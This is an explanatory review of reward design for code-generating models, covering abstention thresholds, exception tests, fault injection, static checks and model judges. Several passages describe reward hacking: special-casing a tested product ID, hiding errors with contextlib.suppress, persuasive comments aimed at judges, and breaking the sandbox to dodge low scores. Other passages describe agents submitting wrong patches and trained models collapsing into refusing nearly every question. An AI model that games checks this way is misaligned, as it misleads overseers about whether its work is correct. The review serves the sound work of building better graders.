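Testing with faults that did not appear in training is important, as a related experiment shows. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests agents that request data from an outside service, which sometimes returns wrong data without reporting an error. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Phi-4-mini, in three ways, all using the same fault, then tested them on that fault and five new ones.

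| Training | Wrong answers, training fault | Wrong answers, new faults | Correct answers, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Examples of refusing to answer | 0% | 7% | 100% |
| Examples of repairing the result | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for false equations | 0% | 29% | 100% |

All three kinds of training looked perfect on the fault they used, and the results differed only on new faults. There, the copy that had learned to refuse did much better than the one that had learned to repair. The difference was larger when the models' word choices included some randomness, with 6% wrong answers for the copy that refused and 90% for the one that repaired. But when the service gave the same wrong answer to every query, all the copies accepted it every time.

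These agents had to notice another system's silent errors, whereas a code-writing model decides whether its own program will produce them. The experiment also changed both the training method and the goal, and none of its versions used an ordinary code reward. It therefore can't show whether such rewards train models to hide errors, but it shows that the same model can learn very different responses to unfamiliar faults.

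## Should a crash cost less than a silent error?

Whether training should penalize a crash less than a silent error depends on how much each harms the program's user, and on how models respond in training when the penalty for stopping is reduced. Nobody has shown that training rewards cause models to hide errors, but a reward can rank outcomes wrongly even if it doesn't have that effect.

### When stopping is the cheaper choice

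Suppose a program is unsure of a value it needs. If it stops, the user pays a cost c, such as the trouble of trying again. If it continues, the value is right with probability p and costs nothing, or wrong with probability 1 − p and costs s. Continuing therefore costs (1 − p)s on average, and stopping is cheaper when

c < (1 − p)s, which is the same as p < 1 − c/s

If the penalty is 1 for a stop and 20 for a wrong result, the program should stop unless the value is at least 95% likely to be right (1 − 1/20 = 0.95).

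The shop's `price_or_last_known` function returns an old price when the database is unreachable. If the price is an hour old and 98% of prices stay the same for an hour, the average penalty for using it is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the checkout should continue. If the price is a week old and only 80% of prices stay the same for a week, the average penalty is 4, so the checkout should stop. The 0 from `price_or_zero` is almost never right, so the average penalty for continuing with it is nearly 20.

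This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the modern form, in which the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection. The system should classify an item only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − c of being right, so if c is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%. Chow assumed that these probabilities are known exactly. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), they are usually unknown in real problems, and the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

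### The thresholds in existing rewards

Every code reward sets a stopping threshold, even if its designers never chose one. It follows from the rewards for passing, stopping and giving a wrong result:

threshold = (stop − wrong) / (pass − wrong)

| Reward | Pass | Stop | Wrong | Stopping pays if p is below | Implied s/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tiers | +1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.23 (never) | 0.81 |
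| Binary | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (never) | 1 |
| Four tiers, with stop and wrong swapped | +1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| Penalty of 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Penalty of 19 | +1 | 0 | −19 | 0.95 | 20 |

The first row has the values that Le and colleagues introduced in CodeRL. The break-even chance of a correct guess is negative under those values, so a model never does better by stopping than by guessing. The last column shows how far a crash and a wrong result each fall below the reward for a pass. The four-tier values would suit a user who loses 1.6 from a crash and only 1.3 from a wrong result. Swapping the two penalties would not change much, since a model would still do better to guess whenever the guess had at least a one-in-five chance of being right.

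To set a chosen threshold t, a designer can give +1 for a pass, 0 for a stop and −λ for wrong output. Continuing then earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Setting that equal to t gives

λ = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.95, the penalty is 0.95/0.05 = 19. In terms of the user's costs, it is s/c − 1.

### Guessing in exams

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same formula for grading language models' answers to questions. They argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess can only help. They prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading, including SWE-bench,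 which checks whether a model's patch to real software passes the project's tests.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Masking an error with a default value is like guessing on an exam, because it sometimes earns the point. Kalai and colleagues' proof about incentives therefore carries over to binary code rewards, but it doesn't show how strongly models respond to those incentives.

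### How a program differs from an exam answer

An exam answer deals with one question, but a program will run on many inputs its author has never seen, and it can raise an exception on one input while handling the rest. The relevant p is therefore the share of cases reaching a particular line in which the fallback would be right, rather than the model's confidence in the whole program. For example, if 99% of orders without a `discount` field have no discount, a default of 0 passes the 0.95 test, even if the model is unsure about the rest of the program.

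Models may also be poor judges of these probabilities. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested whether signs of uncertainty in four small code models could separate programs that would pass their tests from those that would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of 17 signals taken during or after writing scored between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the model and benchmark. Inviting the models to abstain did not reliably stop them from submitting wrong programs. Larger models may do better, and judging a whole program is a different task from judging one fallback.

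The analogy also fails because many crashes are accidents. A model that misspells a table name was probably confident in its code. The code crashed because the database rejected the name, not because the model judged an answer too risky. A reward based only on the outcome gives this crash the same score as a deliberate exception for a missing product. That may be fair to the user, who gets no result in either case. But a deliberate check can run before the function changes any data, whereas a bug may stop it halfway through, as in the double refund. Reducing the penalty for crashes would reduce it for both kinds.

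### Agents that rarely decline a task

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often coding agents submit incorrect work. This study comes from the data company Snowflake and is separate from the Surge AI training run by Mehta, Ritchie and Chen. Four models each attempted 50 real bug reports from five Python projects, five times each.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks where all five runs submitted a patch and none worked |
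|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, although more than half of its patches failed. When a model failed on all five runs, its patches tended to be similar, which suggests a repeated misreading more than bad luck. In one task, the right fix was to remove an unwanted data conversion. On all five runs, Claude instead added a warning about the conversion, and GPT-5 misread the report in the same way. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first resulted in a 44.0% success rate.

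The penalty for wrong patches affects which model looks best. If a wrong patch scored −3 and a missing patch scored 0, Gemini would overtake Claude. A detector for repeated commands flagged every task on which Gemini never submitted a patch, although Mehta describes Gemini's failures as honest. On one of these tasks, Gemini kept rereading the same files until it reached the 250-step limit. This spared the user a wrong result, as an accidental crash would, but it doesn't show that the model decided to stop.

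Mehta also applied the correct fix to ten of the tasks in advance and then gave the models the original bug reports. The models should have changed nothing, but GPT-5 edited the working code in 60% of its runs, and the others did so more often, in up to 90%. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 200 tasks with mostly newer models and found needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if the bug was gone, raised its rate of correct refusals from 60.5% to 88.5%. But when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or wrongly, the same instruction raised its rate of mistaken refusals from 77.3% to 93.6%.

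These studies measure whether an agent declines a task, not whether its programs raise exceptions. An agent that submits the plain `price` with a misspelt table name has failed to abstain, but its program still reports the error. Another agent might be right to submit a correct checkout, even though it contains a needless broad catch that could later hide an error. Rewarding agents for declining hopeless tasks could therefore make them better at abstaining without changing how their programs handle errors.

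### Arguments for penalising crashes more

A crashed program gives its user nothing, which is the simplest defence of the older rewards. This is a good reason to score a crash below a correct result, but not below a wrong one, which can leave the user worse off than no result. If a slightly wrong result is still useful and nothing can restart the program, s may be less than c, in which case the older ordering is right.

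Another defence is that a program that runs to the end may be closer to correct than one that crashes. Some clearly are, such as Sijwali and Saha's example of a program that computes the right number but fails a strict test because it prints "Result:" in front of it.

In experiments on repair, models have mostly fixed crashes more easily than silent errors. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models the error messages from their failed Python programs and up to four chances to fix them. On one set of short problems, the models repaired about 77% of undefined names, which crash a program, but only about 45% of wrong outputs. On a second set, they repaired about 63% of wrong outputs. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, likewise found syntax and runtime errors far easier to correct than logical ones.

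A crash produces a more helpful message than a wrong result does, so code that is easy to repair after a crash was not necessarily nearly correct. Still, there is little evidence here that a wrong result deserves more credit than a crash.

The most serious objection is that penalizing crashes less than silent errors would teach models to write programs that raise an exception whenever a case is hard. Chow's rule describes what a rational agent would do under a given penalty, but training doesn't necessarily produce a rational agent. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on factual questions with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right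 94% to 97% of the time.

The hard questions caused this collapse. Answering them lost points, so training made the model less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones. Once the model almost never answered, it got almost no reward signal that could have corrected it. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model collapsed in the same way and began to recover only after about 6,000 steps.

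Che and colleagues also found that some training methods change the penalty's effect. GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores, so if every other attempt in the group abstains, a wrong answer has the same effect whether the penalty is 1 or 19. The threshold for answering then becomes 0.5, whatever the designer intended.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model that got about 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. Their results imply that it kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but answered at most 3% of problems when the penalty was about 9. Under Chow's rule, it should still have answered any problem it was more than 90% likely to get right.

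Their experiment on code shows a related danger. They rewarded two models for finding bugs, and gave a smaller reward, without checking the answer, for calling a program correct. When the reward for finding bugs was too large, the share of correct programs that the models recognised fell during training, from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

The designer of a code reward therefore can't simply set penalties in proportion to how much each failure harms the user. With a penalty of 19 for a wrong result, always continuing loses points on average unless the model is right more than 95% of the time. But a model learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. If it solves half of them, it averages 0.5 − 0.5 × 19 = −9 by always continuing and 0 by always stopping. Che and colleagues' model stopped answering under these conditions.

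None of these experiments trained a model to write exceptions. A program can raise an exception on one input and still earn points on the rest, so training on code might encourage refusing everything less than training on single questions does. Even so, the results are good evidence against penalising wrong output heavily while giving crashes no penalty.

### Four programs with different costs

Even without these training problems, no single penalty would suit all code. The ratios below are invented, but they show how much the right choice can vary.

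| Program | If it stops | If it continues with a wrong value | s/c | Continue if p is above | Penalty for wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | Its author reads the error and runs it again | Its author believes a wrong figure | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Game | The player loses unsaved progress | A shadow falls in the wrong place | 0.1 | Any value | −0.9 |
| Payment system | The customer tries again | The wrong person pays | 100 | 99% | 99 |
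| Pacemaker | The heart may miss beats it needs | Beats may come at the wrong time | 1 | 0% | 0 |

For the script and the payment system, a crash should be penalized less than a silent error, so the four-tier reward ranks the two in the wrong order. Its ranking is correct for the game, where the negative penalty also means a slightly wrong picture should earn nearly as much as a perfect one.

The pacemaker has the highest stakes of the four but a low ratio, because stopping is as dangerous as a wrong value. If the device could switch to a simple fixed rhythm after an error, stopping the faulty part would do much less harm. That would raise the ratio and justify a much higher threshold. The right penalty therefore depends on the system around the code as well as on what the code does.

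Training problems rarely specify where the solution will run. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect likely harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. That is partly why they want to state the threshold in the prompt, so that one model can adapt to different cases. Early results are discouraging. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that in one experiment, models trained with the threshold in the prompt did not adjust to it. In another, a single model that was told the penalty responded only weakly. A model that writes both a shop's checkout and its product pages would have to adapt better, because it needs a high threshold for the checkout and a low one for the product pages.

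## How can training reward code that reports its errors?

A penalty for crashing punishes deliberate exceptions as well as bugs. A grader can instead trigger an error and check whether the program reports it, either with tests that require an exception or by making a database fail. It can also inspect the code without running it, using fixed rules or a language model.

### Exception tests

None of the shop's price functions so far passes the exception test for the deleted product 904, which expects a `LookupError`. This version does:

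```python
def price_checked(product_id):
    cursor = connect().cursor()
    cursor.execute("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", (product_id,))
    row = cursor.fetchone()
    if row is None:
        raise LookupError(f"no product {product_id}")
    return row[0]
```

Suppose the shop has four ordinary tests, for products that cost 25, 40, 12 and 0 dollars (the last is a free sample). The exception test is the fifth.

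| Function | Ordinary tests passed | Result for product 904 | Binary reward, four tests | Binary reward, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `price_checked` | 4 | Raises `LookupError` | 1 | 1 |
| `price` | 4 | Raises `TypeError` | 1 | 0 |
| `price_or_zero` | 4 | Returns 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always raises `LookupError` | 0 | Raises `LookupError` | 0 | 0 |

One test that expects an exception is enough to make code that masks errors score lower than code that reports them, and the ordinary tests fail a program that always raises an exception. The penalty for masking is much smaller when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, because `price_or_zero` still earns 0.8.

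In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can write code that passes such tests. They took methods from open-source Java projects, deleted the code that raised exceptions, and asked models to put it back. They gave each model the stripped method and its exception tests. A model succeeded if its code passed those tests and any ordinary tests of the same method. The evaluation used 304 methods from 75 projects, with 640 exception tests.

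The researchers compared a basic prompt with their own system, ExCoder, which adds facts about the project, such as how to construct each exception and which lines each test reaches. They also used two tools to generate about 77 more exception tests per method from the original code.

| Model (one attempt) | Developers' tests, basic prompt | Developers' tests, ExCoder | With generated tests, basic prompt | With generated tests, ExCoder |
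|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.7% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 73.4% | 85.9% | 63.6% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4% | 60.2% | 41.3% | 46.0% |

The drop from 95% to 77% suggests how a model could game exception tests. When people inspected Qwen's passing answers, about a quarter behaved differently from the original code. Of those, 63% raised an exception in too few cases and 12% in too many. For example, a Tumblr library lets a video post contain an embed code or a file, but not both. The original method refused a file if any embed code had been set. Qwen's version accepted the file if the embed code was empty, but still passed because the only test used the code "something".

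A model in training could go further and write `if product_id == 904` to raise the error only for the tested product, hiding it for every other missing product. To prevent this, the grader can keep some tests hidden and choose the missing products at random. The task description must also name the expected exception. Otherwise, a model that returns a documented `None` is penalized for a reasonable choice.

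Exception tests take little compute to run, but good ones are scarce. Zhong and colleagues started with 1,099 methods that had exception tests and could use only 304. Zhong, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe exLong, which writes such tests automatically, in *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models*. They built it because developers tend to test the cases where nothing goes wrong. But a tool that derives its tests from existing code will also copy that code's mistakes. If the original function returns 0 for a missing product, no generated test will require an exception.

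In the ExCoder experiments, Qwen's success rate with ExCoder rose from 86% to 96% after up to four rounds of feedback from failed tests and compiler errors, which shows that models can learn something from failing an exception test. The experiments involved no training, so they don't show that rewarding exception tests changes a model's habits.

### Fault injection

A test can trigger an error for a missing product just by asking for one, but a lost connection requires a fault outside the function. In fault injection, the grader causes that fault deliberately. This test makes the database unreachable, checks that the caller receives the error, then restores the database and tries again:

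```python
def test_database_down(monkeypatch):
    def broken_connect():
        raise OperationalError("connection lost")
    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "connect", broken_connect)
    with pytest.raises(OperationalError):
        shop.price(17)
    monkeypatch.undo()
    assert shop.price(17) == 25
```

The plain `price` passes. `price_with_retry` would also pass, after waiting two seconds, but `price_or_zero` would fail because it returns 0. The last line would catch a function that reported the error correctly but then kept using the dead connection.

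For a longer program, the grader can count the database and network calls in a normal run, then repeat the run once per call, making a different call fail each time. A program with ten calls needs 11 runs, so scoring a group of eight such programs takes 88 runs instead of eight. Mahmud and colleagues ran their crash tests in much the same way, and they list older tools with similar methods. Two of these, FATE and DESTINI, injected failures at the points where cloud systems read or write data, then checked whether the systems recovered.

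The hardest part is deciding which responses to an error the grader should accept. A grader that accepts only raised exceptions would penalise a product page that shows an old price, labelled as old, during an outage, or an order function that queues a receipt it can't send.

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults made by fixed rules with faults made by a language model. Each fault was a change to the code of OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. The model's faults led to a wider range of failures. The rules gave more control and repeatability, and more of their faults left the program running while the error spread. Repeatability matters for a reward because programs in the same group should face the same fault. The paper also recommends checking that each fault takes effect. For instance, if a function had loaded all its prices in advance, the broken connection in the test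 above would not test its error handling.

A model could realistically learn to report the injected faults and mask all others. When researchers trained copies of Phi-4-mini to cope with one kind of faulty service, every copy handled that fault perfectly, but they varied widely in how well they handled new ones. The grader should therefore vary the faults and reserve some for evaluation. A program might also detect a fake exception by its message. Blocking the real network connection would prevent that, but it takes longer to set up.

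### Static checks

A static check examines code without running it, so it can find a bad handler that no test reaches. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained a model called DiffuCoder with a reward based only on static checks. The model solved 67.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short exercises, compared with 53.9% after training on test results, and generating and scoring programs cost 9.4% less. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the advantage was much smaller, 15.5% compared with 14.9%.

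Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, came closest to rewarding better error handling. They wrote an analyser that looks for many kinds of problem in Python code, including empty handlers and overly broad catches. It weights each problem from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical flaw and adds the weights to get a total W. The quality score is

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

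and the full reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

Suppose the analyser rates a broad catch as medium, with a weight of 2.5. A program that passes every test but has one broad catch gets a quality score of 1/3.5, or 0.29, and a reward of 0.64. A tidy program that fails every test gets 0.70, so these weights reward avoiding one broad catch more than passing every test.

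The training made only one of the three small models less correct. Qwen 2.5 3B passed 69% of its tests, compared with 57% for a copy trained without the quality score, and human judges preferred its code in 79% of 159 comparisons. The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, fell from 31% to 22%. Robeyns and Aitchison used only 200 problems and did not report how many broad catches remained.

One of their examples shows how a static check can miss code that masks errors. The function adds up certain items in a list. The model copy trained without the quality score caught an `IndexError` that could never occur. The copy trained with the score left out the handler, but began its function by returning 0 if there was no data. That is correct for an empty list, but it also returns 0 for `None`, which would raise a `TypeError` in the other copy's function.

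A model could also evade a rule against `except Exception` on purpose:

```python
def price_or_zero(product_id):
    result = 0
    with contextlib.suppress(Exception):
        result = price(product_id)
    return result
```

This version behaves the same as the original but has no `except` clause. A better rule could catch it, but invented defaults are harder to catch. `item.get("discount", 0)` is right if most items have no discount, while `item.get("price", 0)` is wrong if every item should have a price. The two calls have the same syntax, so a strict rule would penalize good code along with bad.

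Other attempts to train on quality scores have run into the same kind of problem. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward based only on detected defects taught a model to write empty programs or nothing but comments. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of code quality and retested a selection of techniques. One technique gave a model an analyser's warnings to fix. Compared with generating several programs and keeping the best, it was clearly better only at reducing the number of warnings, and a model judge rated the resulting code lower. The review covers readability, speed and security but not reliability, so this result applies to error handling only by analogy.

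### Model judges

A language model that reads the code might recognise that `contextlib.suppress` hides an error, or that every item should have a price. It can also score code that is difficult to run. *Themis* (2026) argues for training models to score code on several criteria, partly because tests need code that runs on its own, and code in real projects rarely does.

Judges usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria to check. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a project and write a rubric for each task, which they used to score proposed patches without running any tests. According to Scale AI, these scores agreed well with the real tests. The ROC-AUC was 0.886, which means that about 89% of the time, a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests would score higher than a randomly chosen patch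 that fails them. The rubrics also revealed some problems that the tests missed.

*AIRA* gives a reason to doubt such judges on error handling. In two of three files, MiniMax M2 passed every check that Parris's scanner had marked as failed. The model consistently overlooked swallowed exceptions, lost audit records, scattered fallbacks and output that was degraded without a warning. On a folder of 58 files, the scanner reported 250 findings and the model reported six.

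The folder figures exaggerate the difference because Parris asked the model for one verdict per check, while the scanner counts every occurrence, and because longer prompts were cut off before the model could read all the code. The single-file prompts weren't cut off, but their results come from an exploratory test of one model.

A newer model did much better on a narrower question. Zhong and colleagues asked two experienced Java programmers and Claude Opus 5 whether Qwen's exception code was equivalent to the original. Each pair of these three judges agreed at 0.77 to 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus 5 had the original code, whereas MiniMax M2 had only a list of checks, but we can't tell how much the original code helped because the models were also different. Still, it seems sensible to give a judge the specification and a specific question,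 such as "What does the caller receive if the database is unreachable?"

Good judges take work to build. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a judge on agents' past work, with human notes on which criteria applied, because an untrained model did not follow the rubric strictly. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark on which open-source developers spent more than 40 hours per task. Its makers also tried to exploit their own rubrics to find loopholes. A training reward needs the same check for loopholes, because a model might learn to add comments like "0 is a safe default here" if they persuade the judge.

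Tests and reviewers can both miss security flaws in automated code repairs. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. Among 1,030 usable attempts, they confirmed 170 "silent failures", in which the code passed the available tests but still had a security flaw. In one, an agent renamed some variables and added a length check but kept the unsafe command it was supposed to replace.

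Four of the seven systems divided the work among several agents. Most of their failures had passed through a reviewer, which rarely flagged the flaw. In a typical case, a planning agent left out a restriction on which files a user could read, a coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result because it worked.

These were security flaws in code by an old, small model, and the researchers chose many of the tasks to find new kinds of failure, so 170 in 1,030 is not a general failure rate. The sample also leaves out any flaw that a reviewer caught and another agent fixed. But a reviewer that checks mainly whether code works would probably overlook a masked error too, since masking makes code appear to work. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever tests are available. One method it describes rewards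 good reasoning only if the code is correct. A designer could likewise count a judge's opinion of error handling only if the code is correct.

### Has anyone trained a model this way?

Robeyns and Aitchison's reward seems to be the only one published in 2025 or 2026 that scores error handling directly. It deducts points for bad handlers but adds none for raising the right exception. No published reward for writing code appears to test whether the code reports injected faults to its caller.

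Some rewards include exception tests indirectly, because the test suites of real projects often contain a few. Nobody seems to have reported how many there are or what effect they have.

Other recent rewards either ignore error reporting or discourage it. Yao and colleagues combine test results with checks for security flaws and type errors, but give −1 to any program that stops with a runtime exception. *RLPF* (2026), which rewards fast programs, gives 0.05 for a crash and 0.10 for a wrong answer, on the grounds that a wrong answer is closer to success. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric that lowers the score of agent actions "likely to result in execution error". Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) lists penalties for complexity, duplication, dead code and departures from a project's conventions, but none for hidden errors. Its penalty for unnecessary branching might discourage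 pointless handlers, but it might also discourage the two-line check in `price_checked`.

Large AI companies may use better rewards without publishing them. OpenAI's prompt against silent defaults shows that the company wants models to avoid masking errors, but it doesn't show whether training rewards them for this.

### When the grader itself fails

A training system can also mask errors. If the sandbox fails to install a library, the tests fail no matter how good the model's code is. Recording a reward of 0 then replaces a failure with a valid number, as `price_or_zero` does. Training treats the 0 as a score for the code and makes the model less likely to write such code.

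*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents. When a setup step fails, the system stops and reports the failure explicitly, "not as zero reward", and the trainer ignores the attempt. This removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on which agent software the model used. In one run, the average score on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150, as if the model had become much worse, but according to the records only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests.

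The team also found masking in their own code. The model they trained passes each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, and the system records which ones so that training can repeat the choice. The buffer for these records was about a quarter of the size it needed to be. When it overflowed, a guard wrote zeros instead of raising an error. When the team found the bug, the system had captured only 24% of the choices.

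In one comparison, the evaluation scored attempts lost to software failures as zero, and four tests of the same model differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When Du and colleagues counted only the tasks that had run, the difference shrank to 0.8 points.

However, if training ignores failed attempts, a model can avoid a low score by breaking the sandbox or exceeding the time limit. LEGO-RL ignores attempts that exceed the time limit, but keeps the scores of those that run out of steps or tokens. It would be safer to ignore only failures that the model can't cause, such as those that occur before it starts work.

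### A reward for the price lookup

A reward for the shop's price lookup can combine ordinary tests, exception tests and fault injection. Suppose the task description says that the function returns the current price, raises a `LookupError` if the product doesn't exist, and passes on an `OperationalError` if the database is unreachable. The grader fills a trial database with random prices, none of them 0, and makes 12 calls:

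- Six calls ask for products that exist.
- Two ask for products that don't exist.
- Two ask for existing products while the database is unreachable.
- Two repeat those requests after the database comes back.

Let v be the share of the first six calls that return the right price, e the share of the four error cases in which the caller receives the specified exception, and r the share of the last two calls that return the right price. The reward is

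reward = v × e × r

The table compares this product with a simple average of the three shares.

| Function | v | e | r | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `price_checked` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `price` | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| `price_or_zero` (never raises) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always raises `LookupError` | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Reports errors but keeps a dead connection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
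| `price` with a misspelt table name | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

`price_or_zero` gets two-thirds of the full reward under the average, although it hides every error. Code that always raises an exception also gets a little. Both get nothing under the product. *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses a similar test for preconditions, the rules for which inputs a function accepts. It separately measures how many valid inputs a rule accepts and how many invalid ones it rejects, so a rule that accepts everything or rejects everything can't do well on both.

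The plain `price` earns 0.5 because it reports an outage correctly but raises a `TypeError` for a missing product. With only the six ordinary tests, it would have tied with `price_or_zero`. The reward is never negative, so a model can't gain by refusing to try, as Che and colleagues' model did when wrong answers lost points. A designer who knows how much each failure harms the user could add a penalty for wrong values, but a model could then gain by refusing.

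The main drawback is that many programs will earn exactly 0, and a group in which every program earns 0 teaches the model nothing. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty helps. Du and colleagues faced the same problem with a binary reward and kept only tasks that a test model solved one to three times in four attempts. In an unfiltered sample, 73% of the tasks were ones the test model never solved, and training on that sample brought no improvement.

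The reward also covers only the errors that the grader causes. A function could report missing products and lost connections but return 0 when the database rejects its password, and it would still earn 1. The grader could add that fault, and a static check or a judge could look for others and deduct a small amount, only from programs that already pass. For a function that writes data, such as `refund`, two successful calls after an outage wouldn't be enough to show recovery, so the grader would also need crash tests like those of Mahmud and colleagues.
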